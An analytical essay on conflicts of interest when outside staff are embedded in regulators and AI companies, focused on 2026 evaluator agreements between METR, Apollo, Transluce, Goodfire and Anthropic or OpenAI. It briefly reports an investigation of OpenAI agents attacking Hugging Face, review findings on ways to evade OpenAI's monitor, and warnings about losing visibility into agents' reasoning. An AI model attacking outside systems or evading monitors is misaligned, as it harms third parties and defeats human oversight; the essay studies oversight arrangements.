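Congress changed the rules in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, a manufacturer can still choose its representatives, but since January 2022 the FAA must approve each new one, normally within 30 days. The FAA can withdraw approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and courts can't review that decision. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a representative's work now breaks the law and faces a civil penalty. Interference includes assigning work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative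 Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, so the reform also addresses the complaint about dual roles.

The host therefore gained a veto over who does its work, and the home organisation's managers lost some of their freedom to pressure the representatives. But the representatives remain employees or contractors of the manufacturer or its suppliers, and the manufacturer still has much influence over their careers. A representative who suffers interference must also report it to an office inside the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA, so someone who feared the consequences of speaking up in 2016 would still have to go to the employer first.

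### Resident examiners and inspectors

American bank supervision offers evidence that staff can also become loyal to the organization where they are placed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, assigns teams of examiners to individual banks and used to base them on the banks' premises. The examiners remain employed by the regulator, so their position resembles that of an evaluator embedded in an AI company.

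In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong. Beim (2014) told the Senate that Dudley had framed the project as a study of systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some banks will bring down many others. Much of what Beim found concerned the examiners. A number of people at the New York Fed believed that supervisors' "excessive deference" to banks had made them less aggressive in finding problems and following them up.

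One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," and Beim printed the remark in a footnote. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked him to take it out, and he refused. He said they gave no argument and were simply embarrassed.

The remark is striking, but only one person made it. Beim gathered opinions from people inside the institution and did not compare resident examiners with those who only visited. His report also criticised a culture too averse to risk to respond quickly to new problems. An examiner who stays quiet because his bosses dislike trouble behaves much like one who has grown fond of the bank. Moving the examiner to another bank might solve the problem of fondness, but he would still have the same bosses.

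Complaints continued after the report. At a 2014 hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), U.S. senators considered accounts by former employees of the New York Fed's examination teams, including the team at JPMorgan.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors permanently at the nuclear plants they inspect, and it has long limited each inspector to seven years at the same plant. That is long enough to learn a complicated plant thoroughly, but it prevents an inspector from spending a whole career beside the same managers. If Beim's supervisor was right about the three weeks, though, both seven years and the four months that Apollo's evaluators will spend at OpenAI are far too long to prevent capture.

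### Remedies and the gaps they leave

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Once Ines declares her shares, her host can discount her advice or keep her away from certain decisions, but this helps only if someone reads the form and acts on it. Disclosure by itself closes none of the channels, because Ines still owns the shares.

The usual next step is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that involve one's own interests. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds research at British universities, has unusually detailed rules for the senior people it borrows. Every secondee must declare their interests once a year and may not use confidential information from the posting in any other role. Senior secondees face further restrictions, which increase with the amount of money at stake.

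The first level covers high-level discussions, such as how to present artificial intelligence in a bid for government funding, and requires only an up-to-date declaration. The second level covers strategy for a particular field. Secondees may contribute their expertise, including to business cases, but may not join formal decisions that could benefit themselves, their institutions or their collaborators. At the third level, where EPSRC designs funding competitions and awards the money, secondees may not influence work in their own field, though they may check whether the documents are clearly written.

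These rules stop a professor from helping to award a grant to her own university, but they still let her help decide how much money AI research should get, which can do more for her department than a single grant. They also require EPSRC to keep a borrowed expert out of the most consequential decisions in her field, even though it borrowed her for her knowledge of that field. This problem would be worse for an AI testing institute. A researcher lent by one of the three or four leading AI companies could have very little to do if she had to recuse herself from everything that affected her employer or its rivals.

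Selling shares on the right terms removes an interest completely. When Ian Hogarth became chair of what is now AISI, he held investments in four companies within its scope. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside the institute's scope.

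The agreement set the price of Hogarth's shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the post, even though he sold them later. If a holding was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 on the day of the sale, he would receive £100,000. So nothing he did as chair could raise what he received, and he had no reason to delay selling.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with outside interests. But he remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and so kept a career in technology investment. The agreement therefore excluded him from Plural's decisions to buy or sell companies directly within the institute's scope. This was sensible, though it again relied on recusal. Selling shares would help less for a secondee than it did for him, because a company that keeps paying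 her may keep giving her new ones.

A host could also insist on paying the salary itself, which is the default in American law. Section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code generally makes it a crime for federal employees to take pay for their government work from anyone else. The ban doesn't apply to people who serve without pay, or to "special government employees", whom agencies appoint for no more than 130 days in a year. Congress has also authorised some staff exchanges in which a private employer keeps paying the person it lends. Where the ban applies, it stops the lender from influencing staff through their salary, but not through the prospect of returning to their old job. It also makes the posting expensive for anyone on an AI company's pay.

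The European Commission lets employers pay the experts they lend to it but forbids the experts to take instructions from those employers. This stops a manager from asking for a gentler report, but the expert can usually guess what the manager would like. Much of the pressure at Boeing came from workloads and schedules, which can push a person towards a quick approval without any instruction.

Waiting periods restrict what people do after they leave a public post, and are meant to keep the hope of a future job from influencing them while they hold it. In Britain, the committee that vetted such moves banned former prime minister Rishi Sunak and his chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, from lobbying for two years, according to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*. Sunak now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and Booth-Smith runs Anthropic's external affairs. The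 bans limit what the two may do for their new employers but did not stop them from taking the jobs, so an official who hopes for such a post still has a reason to please the company.

A cooling-off period hardly works for a secondee, because she is meant to return to her home organisation. The host could at most ask that organisation to keep her off related work for some months, which would annoy an employer that had already done without her. But an evaluation organisation could reasonably bar its embedded staff for, say, a year from joining a company they had examined, which would directly weaken the attraction of a job there.

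Fixed terms limit how long daily contact can influence a secondee. But knowledge is lost when secondees leave, and newcomers depend more on the host's staff for explanations than experienced secondees do. Short postings also keep the home organisation in mind, since a secondee who returns in three months will think about her next appraisal there more often than one with three years left.

The last remedy, a guaranteed return to the old job or an equivalent one, makes an embedded evaluator more independent of the AI company but can tie lent company staff more closely to it. The evaluator can offend the company that hosts her because she has a job to return to elsewhere. The guarantee also protects Ines, since Larch can't dismiss her for an unwelcome finding. But Larch can still pass her over for promotion, and the guarantee makes her more certain to work again for the people she is judging.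 For company staff, resignation breaks the tie more thoroughly. Many of AISI's recruits resigned from AI companies to join it, though even they may want to go back eventually.

### Outside staff in the British technology department

In March 2026 openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that several outside organisations had placed staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for British AI policy. The organisations included Faculty, the company whose shares Hogarth sold, and the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's think tank and consulting firm.

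Faculty lent DSIT a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024. During that year's election campaign, it had already lent someone to Peter Kyle, who became the department's first secretary of state under Labour. That person worked in Kyle's office one day a week for two months, and Labour declared the help as a donation worth £36,000. openDemocracy calculates the rate at about £600 an hour, which makes the loan look more like a substantial gift than spare staff time.

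Since Labour took office, Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both came from other departments, and openDemocracy offers no evidence that the secondee was involved in either. But the government declined to describe the secondee's work and Faculty did not respond, so outsiders can't rule out involvement.

TBI paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to spend 11 months in the department from November 2024. According to his LinkedIn page, he advised on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services, and gave "strategic steer" on its priorities. This work is much closer to making policy than to lending a technical skill. TBI pointed out that he had announced the posting at the time, which answers a charge of secrecy but does little to address concerns about influence.

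Laura Gilbert ran the government's AI incubator until January 2025, left the civil service, and then returned to her old department on secondment for four months. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole in the rules meant to stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Gilbert said the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford, had seconded her to hand her team over to an interim replacement. *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a biography on the website of OpenUK, a body that promotes open technology, supports her account of who employed her. It describes a job at the Ellison Institute with one day a week on secondment to TBI and another to DSIT. If her task was only the handover, the posting was fairly harmless. Still, she was working for two outside organisations and a government department in the same week, and a waiting period does little to restrict former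 officials if they can return as secondees.

A host may also hire someone it has borrowed. Public Digital, a consultancy, lent Emily Middleton to Kyle before the election. After he took over DSIT, she joined it as a senior civil servant on a salary of between £125,000 and £208,000. Nothing suggests that she favoured anyone improperly, but her move shows that a secondee can reasonably hope for a job with the host. In this case, that hope would draw a secondee's loyalty away from her company and towards the government.

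Jim Killock, who runs the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, said the postings brought in "senior officials who know how to do Big Tech's bidding". That goes beyond the evidence, which shows who paid these people and roughly what some of them did, but not that any of them biased a decision. The weakness is in the safeguards. The government said the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees, but it has not published how it applied them to these.

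### Matt Clifford's two jobs

A more senior case tested a recusal plan in public. Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he also became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He meant to keep both roles, and was not a secondee in either.

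Matt Clifford had been subject to conflict-of-interest rules before. When he became the prime minister's adviser on AI in January 2025, he agreed to make no new investments in the field and to do his best to sell his shares in Faculty, at no more than their price when he signed. For ten weeks after leaving, he was to give no investment advice to Entrepreneur First, the firm he had co-founded, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). Those terms covered investments, but his new conflict came from a job, so selling shares could not resolve it.

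The science minister, Chris McDonald, described the sequence of events in a letter to Parliament's technology committee (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July 2026 and assessed whether he could stay. In August they agreed on safeguards with him. He would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody would use information from ARIA to the company's advantage. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. By 6 September he had decided to resign.

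ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, so its chair, Matt Clifford, was now working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said that he neither took part in those dealings nor saw them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has alleged any impropriety. Clifford said he resigned because he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had called the overlap a clear conflict of interest.

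Recusal works best when a conflict affects a few decisions that everyone can identify in advance, such as ARIA's supply contract. But Clifford's new job was to represent Anthropic to governments, including the one that funds ARIA, so the conflict was not confined to particular agenda items. He would also have brought knowledge from each role into the other. Tom Brake, director of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that people who leave government for AI companies take with them knowledge of sensitive policy that can weaken the government's position when it later wants to urge caution.

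Clifford said that the Secretary of State had asked him to stay until 6 November during the search for a successor, according to The Next Web. McDonald agreed, but on tougher terms for those two months. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly through their effect on the wider AI sector. ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards, and it could not form any partnership with Anthropic during the period. The partnership ban doesn't depend on Clifford's behaviour, because it removes the decision he might have influenced. But it also made ARIA forgo even a good partnership, which a public body could hardly accept for years.

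A secondee's conflict would be narrower than Clifford's, since she normally stops working for the home organisation while she is away. But it would be worse in another respect, because leaving the posting would not end it. Clifford could end his conflict by giving up one of his two jobs, and did so within a week, whereas a secondee who gives up the posting goes straight back to the company with what she has learned.

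### The case for borrowing from companies

The government defends its secondments, and a spokesperson told openDemocracy that it would "make no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry. The argument for secondments is strong, because the people who know most about advanced AI work mainly for the companies that build it, and AISI can't match their pay. Refusing secondees also wouldn't make a department independent of industry, because officials would still need the knowledge and would get it from consultants or the companies' lobbyists, who owe the public even less than secondees do.

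Some arrangements weaken lent staff's ties to a company and keep much of the benefit. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced a programme in which a group of AI specialists will spend a year building tools for public services. Meta has given $1 million for the group, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, runs the programme. Because the money passes through the institute, Meta has no obvious say over any specialist's promotion, though the institute may well hope for another grant. The tools will be open-source, so departments won't have to buy them from Meta.

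Anthropic's engineers are closer to ordinary lent staff. They are to work alongside civil servants on an assistant for the government's website, which will initially help people look for jobs. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reports an emphasis on transferring skills so that the government can maintain the system itself. If that succeeds, the government will have less need to borrow staff. But the assistant runs on Anthropic's model, Claude, so engineers who teach officials to rely on it also benefit their employer.

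The need for expertise is a good reason to borrow an engineer who can explain how a model works or find a flaw in a test, but a much weaker reason to let a company's employee help set priorities for the industry, since officials, academics and people with no stake in the outcome can do that too. To tell these postings apart, the public needs to know who each secondee is, who pays them and what they work on. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that secondments of researchers into government had become more common, but that poor data made it difficult to say even how many there were.

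## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Before the autumn of 2026, AI companies usually kept the right to approve anything outside evaluators published about them. According to contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025, its assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and submitted their work for written approval, which OpenAI said it used to check confidentiality and accuracy. Confidential information included everything an unreleased model produced, anything an assessor discovered by using one, and the terms of the contract. So an assessor who found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model could not tell anyone without OpenAI's consent.

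In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to cross the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations within the scope OpenAI had set, and disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its public summary.

Despite the approval right, METR, Apollo and other evaluators published reports on OpenAI's models after review, but readers couldn't tell what the review had removed.

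### Two investigations at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

The two METR staff members and one Redwood Research employee who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in OpenAI's offices. They did not have time to read most of the records themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, an awkward way to investigate misbehaving agents. They described the judgement and reliability of the agents they used as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

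METR published the team's report in late August. OpenAI had changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relayed a Reuters investigation. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. If the account is right, OpenAI's edits went well beyond protecting confidential information.

In the other investigation that summer, METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system. Their two researchers had deep access, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they had been able to make such disclosures in some earlier work. The evaluators said they expected more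 openness in future.

The public also waited ten weeks for the summary, from the end of the review on 11 August to 22 October. By then it described a system that OpenAI had begun expanding while the researchers were still testing it. Some delay was reasonable because the report described ways to evade the monitor, and OpenAI needed time to fix the weaknesses. But customers and lawmakers did not learn until late October what state OpenAI's monitoring had been in during July.

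### The September pledges

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI made much more generous promises to outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay to bring such evaluators into AI companies. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and how well its models were aligned, meaning how reliably the models act as their developers intend. He also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

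Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, matched the offer on 12 September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

The pledges covered both evaluators' access to information and their freedom to publish. Each is much less useful without the other. Evaluators who need approval to publish are effectively consultants to the company, even if they can read everything. If they can publish freely but see only selected files, they may unknowingly publish a misleadingly favorable report.

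OpenAI began to qualify its promise almost at once. On 22 September it published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also wanted the two sides to agree on scope and access before testing began. Assessors would control their findings, but the company could protect sensitive information.

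As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The Indian Express ran the Reuters report as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

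The companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another would have barred evaluators from working at a second company while embedded at the first. The second proposal has a serious drawback, because few organisations can do this work and METR now does it for both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR would have to choose between them if the ban applied to whole organisations. Restricting only individuals would be much less disruptive.

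A trade secret may also be evidence of risk. For example, a new training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read could be both valuable to competitors and something the public needs to know about. No definition of confidential information can fully separate the two, so it matters a lot who decides disputed cases.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. News reports of the agreement mentioned no end date.

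METR had reviewed parts of several Anthropic risk reports since October 2025, and in March it had published the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring by a METR staff member. This history probably helped METR get better terms than a newcomer would have.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can then say publicly what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

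News outlets described the categories slightly differently. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (the design of the neural network) as things that Anthropic may remove from a report. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the same three as off limits to METR. METR can object to a particular deletion if it has seen the document, but if it never sees the document, it may not know there is anything to object to.

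Legally privileged information could be the most troublesome category. Lawyers often take over the internal investigation of a serious incident, and privilege may then cover their advice and much of what they write. If an Anthropic agent broke into another company's network, METR should still have access to the logs but might not see Anthropic's fullest account of what went wrong.

METR is also limited by the size of its team. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people could not audit a leading AI company. Employee-level access lets the team see as many documents as an employee can, and six people who also design their own tests will leave many of them unread. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators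 place in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established process.

He is probably right, and the Hugging Face investigation supports his view. But METR can be useful without reading everything. A tax authority audits only a small share of returns, yet the possibility of an audit still affects what people write on the others. It matters more that METR, rather than Anthropic, chooses the sample.

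### Anthropic's other evaluators

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the third also have employee-like access, but their publication rights are similar to those in the second.

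The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Anthropic starts new evaluators in the lowest tier to give them time to learn how its models work and to establish a relationship with the company. This is sensible for security, but it also means that Anthropic decides whether its own evaluators get promoted. An evaluator who hopes to reach the second tier has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, just as a lent researcher has a reason to please the employer who will appraise her. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing its criteria for promotion or by letting an outside body apply them.

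In September Anthropic named a commercial firm, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is the AI company that had lent staff to the British government, and it now belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Its planned work includes testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports, so Faculty may well have less freedom than METR.

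Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. It earns money by helping large businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to such customers. A damaging report from Faculty could make Claude harder for Accenture, Faculty's parent company, to sell. METR has no consulting business to protect. But Accenture is large enough to lose an evaluation contract without much trouble, while a small evaluator might not be. Faculty's reports would be more convincing if Anthropic gave up its right to approve them, because readers have little reason to be reassured when one commercial partner approves another's work.

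### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's announcement on 16 November covered four agreements, with different terms for each assessor. OpenAI also published common protocols on matters such as dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and the time allowed for fixing problems before publication. It said it had developed them with input from the assessors.

Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. Its four-month search for subversion will produce two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each report will list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

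OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can ask it to add people to the list. If someone not on the list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

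METR's agreement with OpenAI is much narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It can sample the run's checkpoints, the records of OpenAI's monitors, and records of what the model did in training and tests. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed to a broader review of the monitoring system, but they haven't settled its scope. OpenAI did not announce how long either assessment would last.

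In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. It wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Ideally, its researchers would have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than this proposal.

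Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, has six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training. It has access to selected models, the tests and their results, documents from OpenAI's safety cases (the company's written arguments that a model is safe enough), and researchers whom OpenAI has approved. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. The two organizations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would get access to more models and learn how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

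The ban on publishing results about internal models is a severe restriction. Apollo's case for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed a serious fault in such a model, OpenAI would learn about it but the public would not.

Goodfire's terms are the vaguest. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to examine what happens inside models during training, with what Goodfire calls deep access to OpenAI's systems, and will publish what they learn as the work progresses. OpenAI did not announce how long the work will last. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire also knows that the company it is examining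 might pay a very large sum for it, and rules about redactions can't address that.

### What Apollo may repeat

Interviews are often the quickest way to find a problem, because an engineer may know about one that nobody has written down. In Apollo's agreement, a rule on *attestation* (OpenAI's formal confirmation that a statement is true) restricts what Apollo can do with such information.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that his team ignored warnings from a monitor for two weeks. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can discuss it properly. If he is on the list, they can talk, but Apollo still can't publish what he said and has to ask OpenAI for an attestation.

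If OpenAI confirms the statement, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for other evidence, such as records that show unanswered warnings during those two weeks. If the records are good enough, it can publish the finding anyway, though OpenAI may still ask for redactions. If it finds no such evidence, Apollo leaves the engineer's story out of the report and can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm the statement and explain how this limits its conclusions.

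The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees misremember, exaggerate and repeat rumours, and a report that relied on one engineer's grievance could be badly wrong. A formal confirmation is also better evidence than a casual remark, because the company can't easily disown it later.

The independent route still depends on OpenAI, because Apollo needs documents to prove the engineer right and OpenAI decides which documents Apollo sees. If OpenAI refused both to attest and to hand over the records, it would suppress the finding, even if it had an honest reason for each refusal.

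The request for attestation may also expose the engineer. OpenAI knows which employees are on the list, and perhaps only two of them work on that monitor. Apollo could hide the source by asking about several topics at once or by waiting a few weeks, but it couldn't do much to protect someone who was the only person who knew.

Readers learn more from a refusal if OpenAI rarely refuses to confirm harmless statements. Suppose Apollo requests 100 attestations, 20 of the statements would damage OpenAI, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 18 of those 20. If it also refuses 4 of the 80 harmless ones, 18 of its 22 refusals (82%) conceal something damaging, and readers would be right to suspect every refusal. If it refuses 40 of the harmless ones, only 18 of its 58 refusals (31%) conceal something damaging, so a refusal is much weaker evidence that OpenAI is hiding something.

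These numbers are invented, but OpenAI does have an incentive to refuse often for routine reasons, because each refusal then reveals less. Cautious lawyers could produce this effect without any intent to deceive. OpenAI had good reason for caution, since California sued it over its agents' behaviour in the same week as the announcement, as ITPro reported. Apollo could help its readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused, if the agreement allows that.

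### Who holds which power

The agreements divide authority in noticeably different ways.

| Agreement | Who sets the question | Who grants access | Who selects people | Who approves the text | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, at roughly the level of its own risk teams | Anthropic chose METR and encourages its staff to talk | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Either side |
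| SecureBio at Anthropic | The scope is one chapter of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic chose SecureBio | Anthropic | Either side |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Both, through four agreed claims | OpenAI | OpenAI chose Apollo and picks the interviewees | Apollo, subject to redactions and attestation | Either side |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one agreed training run | OpenAI | OpenAI chose METR | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Either side |
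| Transluce at OpenAI | Both, within OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI | OpenAI chose Transluce and picks the researchers it can consult | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions, with nothing on internal-only models | Either side |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI chose Goodfire | Goodfire, after OpenAI's redactions | Either side |

The last column is an inference from who owns the systems and who employs the staff. A company can cut off access to its systems regardless of the contract, and an evaluator can withdraw its staff. In many cases, OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

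Control over what evaluators investigate and what they can access probably limits what readers learn more than redaction does, though public argument has concentrated on redaction. A redaction is usually detectable. Under the terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI, the evaluator can say that something is missing and explain why it matters. When OpenAI restricts METR to one training run, the other runs don't appear in METR's report and no redaction marks their absence, so a reader might reasonably conclude that METR looked for misbehaviour at OpenAI and reported what it found.

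OpenAI disclosed the restriction in this case, but in a footnote to its own announcement. A limit on scope can be as visible as a redaction if the evaluator states it prominently, so Apollo's promise to list the questions it could not assess is valuable. But Apollo can list only the questions it thought of. An evaluator with wider access might find an unexpected problem, as METR and Redwood did in the monitoring review, and that is much less likely when the company has selected the files.

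SecureBio is the exception. Power over the text matters most in this case, because Anthropic can refuse to publish SecureBio's review.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers while it was negotiating with evaluators. Tomek Korbak worked on its safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

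OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for handling confidential information outside approved procedures. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relayed The Wall Street Journal's report, the alleged breaches included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The company did not identify the material or the organisation, and the Journal did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

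Korbak made that link himself on 8 October. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was different. For months he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he suspected that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

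Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, Global News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

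OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It signed four of them in the following weeks, so Korbak's fear that it would abandon METR altogether did not come true.

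Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI won't describe the breach, which is normal in an employment dispute but means that nobody outside can check its strongest claim. The three people it accuses have an obvious interest in a flattering explanation. Still, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. OpenAI says the three shared information improperly, and two of them say the company complained about their contact with outside organisations. The dispute is largely about whether the sharing was authorised.

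For embedded evaluation, the dismissal's effect on other employees may matter more than whether it was justified. An OpenAI engineer thinking of telling Apollo about ignored warnings now knows that the company dismissed the man whose job was to talk to METR, and that he says nobody told him what he had done wrong. She may sensibly decide to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this fear considerably by publishing exactly what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic's encouragement to share information is a step in this direction, but a written protection would reassure employees more.

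### How far the pilots fall short of the pledge

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's pilots are far weaker than what Altman promised in September. The pilots are short, the assessors can't read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts whom they can interview. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She probably meant Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI's descriptions of their access include researchers who can provide context, while its description of METR's does not.

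Korbak objected that auditors with employee-level access are quite different from auditors hired "to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why the auditors had to negotiate for something Altman had already promised in public.

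Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the four assessments because none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function. Apollo, METR and Transluce will all study models, tests or monitors. This work is valuable, but a company can have excellent monitors and still ignore its own rules about when to stop a training run. At Anthropic, METR's remit explicitly includes the company's practices. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily and the partners are credible. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls METR's scope extremely narrow but also considers the four projects reasonable collaborations.

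OpenAI defends the limits on grounds of security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also says that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet, that this is a first phase, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

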